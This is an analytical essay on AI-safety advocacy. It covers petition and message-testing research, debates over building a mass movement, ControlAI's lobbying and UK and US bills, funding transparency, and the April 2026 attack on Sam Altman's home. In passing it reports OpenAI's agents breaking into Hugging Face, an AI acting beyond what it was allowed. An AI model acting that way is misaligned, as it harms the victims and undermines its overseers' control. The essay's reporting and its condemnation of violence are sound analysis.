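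Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between intention and action on AI in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an invented politician who was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced about the effects of AI and automation on work, and the rest read nothing. Participants could then choose a petition to support and, at the end of the survey, follow a link to sign it on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign, but only around 3% did.

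The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the share who mentioned job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. It had no significant effect on whether people said they would sign anything. The optimistic and balanced statements each made people about three points less willing to sign. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

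These results are awkward for campaigners who lead with present harms, because job loss is one of their best subjects and a speech about it produced no extra signatures. The results are also hard to reconcile with the finding about anger. Just over half of those who actually signed chose the balanced petition, which called for both promoting the technology and protecting workers. In the follow-up, people associated that petition with anger and fear less than they did the other two. A calm, moderate demand may attract signatures that an angry one would lose, though it may not bring people out to march.

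Procedure probably explains much of the difference between 3% signing in this study and over a quarter in Social Change Lab's trial. Battiston's participants had to leave the survey and sign publicly on another website. British people in 2026 may also have been readier to act on AI than Americans, Germans and Italians were in 2024.

### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Some critics oppose extinction talk for a different reason: it might hold people's attention so well that present harms get neglected. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors made a version of this charge against the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The argument is that attention is limited, so a parliament that spends time on superintelligence has less for false arrests or stolen artwork. It also suits AI companies if people argue about what their products might do one day instead of what they do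 now.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how news headlines about AI affect public opinion, with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe, an immediate danger to society or a benefit. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Worrying about one danger from AI does not seem to make people worry less about another.

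This is good evidence against the claim that extinction placards make passers-by care less about deepfakes. It is little evidence about lawmakers, whose timetables are limited, or about newspapers and charitable funders. Researchers could test the claim for these groups by counting parliamentary hours, articles or grants before and after a burst of extinction news such as the one in September 2026. If attention to facial recognition and copyright fell while the total for AI stayed the same, that would support the critics.

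Campaigners worried about extinction have a similar complaint about talk of present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over harms such as suicides linked to chatbots will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the anger could lead only to age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without restraining the most capable models.

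### Have the results gone out of date?

Nearly all this evidence predates Coxon's resignation in September 2026 and the warnings that followed. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues pointed out that hardly anybody searched for "AI extinction". That argument is much weaker now that so many people have followed the subject in the news.

The news can affect the results of message tests. Social Change Lab noticed that anger about child safety surged in people's written answers during the week when the scandal over Grok's undressed images peaked. The autumn's warnings could have had the same effect on anger about extinction. They also differed from older warnings in two ways that matter if anger and closeness drive action. They referred to a real break-in, and they gave people someone to blame, because Coxon accused people at AI companies of building something that they themselves thought could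 kill everyone. A reader can be angry about that without understanding alignment.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) hints at how the break-in might be useful to campaigners. In July and August the research firm played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The account that worked with all the groups began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, and only then to future catastrophe. This approach is promising, but focus groups are small and participants didn't have to do anything, so the tests don't show that it moves people to act. They do suggest that campaigners who stress extinction and those who stress present harms may disagree partly about which to mention first.

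The polls hardly moved in September, which is a reason not to expect much change. Extinction may do better now than 14 out of 100, but it is unlikely to have overtaken the environment. Data-centre opponents still won nearly every local vote in November.

### What a better test would measure

A convincing trial would compare five groups. One would read only about present harms and another only about extinction. Two more would read about both, in opposite orders. The last would read something neutral about AI, because without that group the researchers couldn't tell whether a message works better than no message. They would then count actions that require some effort or sacrifice, such as signing in public, emailing a representative, giving away part of the survey fee or turning up to a meeting. They would count again three months later, since the effects in Battiston's study did not last two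 months.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 3% of people sign after the neutral text, as in Battiston and colleagues, and a good message raises this to 4%, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group, or more than 26,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Surveys of that size are expensive, but advertising is cheaper, as the climate experiment with 350,000 people showed. PauseAI could do much of the work itself by sending different leaflets to randomly chosen neighbourhoods and counting who joins. That would also pick up the few people who respond strongly, whom an average can hide.

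The trial should also ask people what they want done. Someone who signs because of a data centre's water use may be satisfied with a water limit, so a group campaigning for a pause would need to know how many of its new supporters had joined for other reasons.

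## What public campaigns achieve, and whether they do harm

Some people who take AI's dangers seriously oppose building a popular movement to address them. In September 2025 the AI policy researcher and writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, urged funders and established AI safety organisations to keep away from such efforts. Leicht thinks a popular movement would hurt the cause it set out to help.

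### How a movement might backfire

Useful AI policy changes quickly because the technology does, but people who have marched for a demand tend to see any change in it as betrayal. Leicht's examples were two of PauseAI's 2024 proposals, a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a limit of 10^25 calculations in training, which he thought basically unworkable a year later. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Campaigners against extinction risk have no comparable way to tell whether the risk is falling, so they have no agreed reason to change course.

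Campaigners can write demands that stay relevant for longer. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, also starts from 10^25 calculations, but the head of a new department would adjust the number every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Leicht also thought campaigners had no single demand as big as leaving the European Union, which had united British voters with very different motives, but they got one a month later with the Statement on Superintelligence.

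Leicht expects other causes to take over the movement. Arguments about loss of control have never drawn a crowd alone, so organisers will have to rely on fears about jobs, environmental worries and dislike of technology companies, and those causes have simpler demands. The October walkouts partly support his prediction, since marchers in Denver asked for a moratorium on data centres. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, made a similar prediction in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

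A group can protect itself by welcoming people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions, as PauseAI's American branch does. A coalition cannot impose that rule on its partners' own members. But Sanders, the movement's most prominent recruit in Congress, has so far moved towards the extinction argument. Having built a career on attacking billionaires, he visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in February 2026 to meet Soares and Yudkowsky, and seven months later he introduced a bill against superintelligence.

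The public already wants rules on AI, and Leicht fears that organisers will make this support look manufactured. In 2025, 99 American senators voted down a proposal to stop states from making their own AI laws. He thinks they did so because they believed the voters who objected were acting on their own. If a well-funded group had spent the previous year recruiting those voters, the proposal's supporters could have dismissed their objections as the group's work. PauseAI did campaign on the issue, but by Leicht's account its part was tiny compared with Steve Bannon's.

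He also expects people who know little else about AI safety to form their idea of it from the loudest protest. Officials could then stop listening to an expert who has advised them for years because of something a stranger shouted outside an office, especially if the same donors had funded both.

Leicht would prefer many narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular stake. He holds up as an example Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material. The campaign against nudification apps is also narrow in this way, and it got much of what it wanted within a year. But neither effort slows the development of more capable models, which is what PauseAI's members joined to do.

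### Why others want a crowd

Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, expects Congress to legislate on AI with or without safety experts, and organised voters to shape the result. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, McCoy argues that persuasion alone will never outweigh the industry's money. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million. Safety experts cannot match that sum, but they could ally with people who can withhold votes or labour.

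John Sherman, a former television producer from Baltimore, came to the subject through a magazine article by Yudkowsky. He still worries mainly about extinction, but he wants campaigners to "run full speed ahead" towards parents and the neighbours of data centres. "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," he told Transformer. He complains that colleagues who refuse are "not getting anywhere".

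The insiders' record partly supports him. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included transparency rules that safety advocates had wanted, but President Trump rescinded the order. The EU wrote safety testing into its AI Act, then moved to weaken and delay parts of the law. Few voters complained, because few had asked for either measure. Britain's AI Security Institute, another insider achievement, has lasted better, and in November 2026 it was briefing the prime minister on the dangers of self-improving AI.

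The coalition McCoy and Sherman want already exists among leaders. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The scheduled speakers included Sanders, Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the heads of America's main union federation and a large teachers' union, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). It is much less certain whether union members would strike or change their vote over superintelligence.

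Joseph Miller of PauseAI's British branch takes as a model the campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing popular support and beat an industry deeply embedded in the economy. The campaign kept one demand for two decades, from the founding of its committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807. That counts against Leicht's fear that demands must go stale, but two decades is far too slow for anyone who shares Jacob Coxon's timetable.

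### Briefings and letters

ControlAI is the best case for testing these theories because it has both lobbied lawmakers directly and asked citizens to write to them. Its head, Miotti (posting as Andrea, 2026), reported that more than 110 British lawmakers had backed its campaign by January 2026. Over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used its tools to send 160,000 messages. ControlAI has since reported over 195,000 messages to American officials alone.

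The statement that British lawmakers signed is milder than ControlAI's own position. It mentions the risk of extinction, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but not for a ban.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza (2026) and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns. By 5 May 2026, about three full-time staff, who started with no contacts in Parliament, had recruited 125 lawmakers as signatories. Both writers disclose that they belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and that they invited ControlAI to comment on their draft. They also chose which campaigns to compare.

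| Campaign | Support gained | Time | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 lawmakers, including 32 outside Westminster | 16 months | Private briefings |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | About 5½ years | Pressure from constituents |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Public pressure and local referendums |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs' signatures on a motion, and an Act | 3½ years | Mass letter-writing and a coalition |

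The forum post ranks ControlAI at or near the top for speed, but this depends on counting all lawmakers equally. Only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, and on MPs alone the People's Pledge recruited about two and a half times as fast. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, a director with deep Labour connections and a public that already wanted a referendum. ControlAI's result is still impressive for three people introducing an idea that many lawmakers had never heard of.

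Citizens' emails produced few of the 125 lawmakers' signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza credits them with roughly 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. About half of the lawmakers who had not already signed when they were briefed signed afterward. If the 160 or so meetings were all with different people, that rate accounts for fewer than 80 signatures, so a fair number must have signed without needing a briefing. Either way, professional staff did most of the work, as Leicht would have predicted.

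However, signing a statement is very easy for a backbencher, while passing a law takes government time and votes. On legislation, the Big Ask, the mass campaign in the table, did far better. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for it, a coalition of over 100 organisations backed it, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. Climate change was already a familiar worry, so the letters were not the only reason for the bill. Still, a minister considering a new law has more reason to care how many voters support it than a backbencher has when deciding whether to sign a statement.

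ControlAI also competed with the industry for the government's attention. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and AI companies or their allies, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one.

### What became of the bills

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. It would have given ministers "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills, and could have appealed to the High Court, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).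 Eleven MPs backed the amendment, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, as Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported.

The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June but did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), an MP's record of the day, lists three votes before the bill passed, all on other proposals. Members of the House of Lords then proposed similar powers. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office rejected the proposal, telling the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" because blocking a system at home would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere.

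On 8 September, Sobel introduced a second measure, a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban superintelligence outright. It defines superintelligence by what a system could do to human authorities, such as neutralising or circumventing them. The bill would create new criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from backbenchers very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support, but the government called the bill the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

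By these measures the campaign has changed no British law, but government policy has moved in its direction. In October ministers proposed their own clause for the cybersecurity bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). At the end of November Burnham called for international agreement that people must always keep control of AI, and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies next year. The lawmakers' September letter had asked him to use that role to pursue a treaty.

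10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes Burnham's alarm to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of the AI companies, and also mentions a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. It does not credit the letter, but politicians seldom credit lobbyists, so the omission is only weak evidence against ControlAI's influence. The evidence shows at most that 70 lawmakers had already made the request when events gave Burnham a reason to grant part of it.

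In the United States, events seem to have mattered even more. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, members of both parties proposed audits of AI developers, mandatory shutdown mechanisms and standards for controlling agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Coxon's resignation in September added urgency. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, said it was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher".

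That resignation did not prompt Sanders and Casar's bill, which they had announced a few days earlier, on 3 September. Their bill also goes further than the one ControlAI wanted. Miotti had shared a draft with congressional offices that would ban only superintelligence. Sanders and Casar would also pause all advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and rules, with up to 20 years in prison for reckless breaches of some provisions. This is closer to PauseAI's demand, though there is no evidence that PauseAI's members persuaded them.

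Sanders told reporters he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be asleep at the wheel, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The day before, Trump had promised the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence, apparently unaware of what the word means to researchers. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November and will lapse unless Congress passes them by early January. Their sponsors want to make the bill a Democratic priority. That may be the quickest way to a vote, but Felix de Simone, the organising director of PauseAI's American branch, thinks campaigners must avoid the partisan divide that has slowed action on climate change "at all costs".

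### Organised opinion and invented opinion

Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm backs Leading the Future, has dismissed talk of AI's risks as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". This is a charge of astroturfing, or passing off a sponsor's campaign as spontaneous. Leicht reports that officials in the Trump administration already track where AI safety groups get their money and dismiss much of what those groups tell them.

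A campaign with a rich donor can still reflect real public opinion. A wealthy businessman chaired the People's Pledge, but YouGov had found 61% support for a referendum before the campaign began. In other cases, the opinions are invented. When America's communications regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, and a student on the other side had submitted more than 7 million under made-up names.

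A fair test is therefore whether a campaign's supporters exist, whether they know what they are endorsing, and whether they would say much the same to a pollster with no stake in the answer. Outsiders also need to know who paid for the campaign, because otherwise they cannot check the other points.

ControlAI's letter-writers do fairly well on this test. Filling in a template is still a choice, as signing a petition is. But the figures to January 2026 average about five messages per person, so a congressional office that counts messages will greatly overestimate how many people wrote. Independent polls support the letter-writers more clearly on rules and human control than on a ban.

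The videos are harder to judge. By January 2026 ControlAI had worked on 14 of them with online creators who had more than 20 million subscribers combined. Another programme, the Frame Fellowship, spends eight weeks helping creators explain AI safety, and Michaël Trazzi was one of its fellows. Campaigners can reasonably train people to explain a cause. But subscribers trust a creator partly because they assume the opinions are the creator's own, so anyone who takes money for such a video should say so in it.

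Several groups are weakest on funding transparency. Irreplaceable names no donors, and Pull the Plug has an anonymous backer from the AI industry. Irreplaceable's partner unions have real members who elect their leaders, which is good evidence that some people hold the views in its platform, but keeping donors secret invites the attack that Leicht predicts.

Leading the Future discloses more, because American law requires political funds like it to report their donors. Its backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and it openly supports candidates who favour the industry. It is hardly astroturf, because it does not pose as a grassroots movement. But it has little public support, as only 9% of Americans opposed independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's September poll. Campaigners have more public support than the industry but less money, and they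 are sometimes reluctant to say who funds them, while the industry has mostly declared its funding.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a document on him listing other AI executives' names and home addresses. He had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's Discord server, a public chat forum. Within two days police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected with him, over shots fired at the same house.

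PauseAI, which prohibits illegal protest, said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Posting in a public forum does not make someone a member, and 34 messages in two years is not many. The link shows little more than that the suspect had read and discussed the same arguments as PauseAI's supporters.

Those arguments might push people towards violence, since somebody who truly believes that a company is about to kill everyone could conclude that burning down its offices would save lives. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety dropped John Sherman as its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of a podcast in which he had called burning down the AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the language and had meant that a public that understood the risk would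 reasonably want to shut AI down.

Transformer's article on the attack argues the opposite. Climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without much violence against oil executives, and organising gives frightened people something useful to do. This is plausible, but the comparison slightly understates the risk of violence from AI campaigns. Climate harm unfolds over generations, whereas Coxon warned that the world had until 2030, and a few well-known people run the AI companies. A closer parallel may be the British campaign against the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences, which also focused on one firm's staff. Men with clubs beat its managing director outside his home in 2001, and courts later jailed several of the campaign's leaders for blackmail.

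People in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while the jokes and praise that Transformer found on social media came from outside the field. They resembled the praise for the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024, a crime that had nothing to do with extinction. Anger at rich executives can evidently attract support for violence too, so campaigners who drop extinction in favour of anger about jobs would not avoid the problem.

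One attack is not enough evidence to tell how much risk such talk adds. Thousands of people have campaigned against superintelligence, almost all of them peacefully, but the police worry about the rare violence. As precautions, groups can easily moderate their forums, report threats (as Stop AI said it did in 2025), and avoid suggesting that people who work at AI companies deserve to be harmed.

The attack also didn't visibly damage the experts' credibility, which is the harm Leicht would have feared. Five months later, former ministers signed a letter that ControlAI published. But the Hugging Face break-in happened in between and may have hidden any damage.

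### Radical wings and genetically modified crops

Research on other movements suggests that a radical wing can help moderates as long as people can tell the two apart. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found in experiments with fictional animal-rights and climate groups that a radical faction's extreme tactics increased support for a moderate faction, which looked reasonable by comparison. Social Change Lab found something similar with Insulate Britain, whose members blocked motorways in 2021. The public disliked the roadblocks and the group thought it had failed, but home insulation got far more attention, and moderate groups later won policy changes.

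Violence is riskier. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of American protests in the 1960s found that peaceful ones moved white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. Leicht accepts that radicals sometimes help, but objects that in AI safety the same donors may fund both radicals and moderates, so the public will not see them as separate. That objection becomes weaker the more clearly PauseAI keeps apart from groups that break the law.

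The campaign against genetically modified crops shows that a broad coalition can hold back a technology. In the late 1990s European environmentalists, organic farmers and shoppers who distrusted the American company Monsanto persuaded supermarkets to drop modified ingredients. In July 1999 the director of Greenpeace in Britain and 27 others cut down a field of trial maize, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow only one, a maize planted mostly in Spain.

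This was roughly the alliance that McCoy and Sherman would like to build, and it won. The case also fits Leicht's warning. In 2016 America's National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no sign that the modified foods on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones, but Greenpeace did not change its position. Some of the harm fell on people who had taken no part in the argument. Golden Rice, developed around 2000 to prevent vitamin A deficiency, was approved for planting in the Philippines only in 2021. An appeals court withdrew the permit three years later after opponents, including Greenpeace, sued. Breeders had also struggled for years to make the rice yield well, so campaigners caused only part of the delay.

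Many of the warnings about AI come from the people building it, whereas plant scientists mostly defended modified crops, so AI campaigners have more reason to hold their position. Their task is also harder, because shoppers could refuse modified food, but nobody can avoid the effects of a superintelligence by declining to use it. European campaigners could accept farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina planting modified crops on a vast scale, because they had kept the crops out of their own fields. PauseAI wants an international agreement because it could not accept other countries building a superintelligence.
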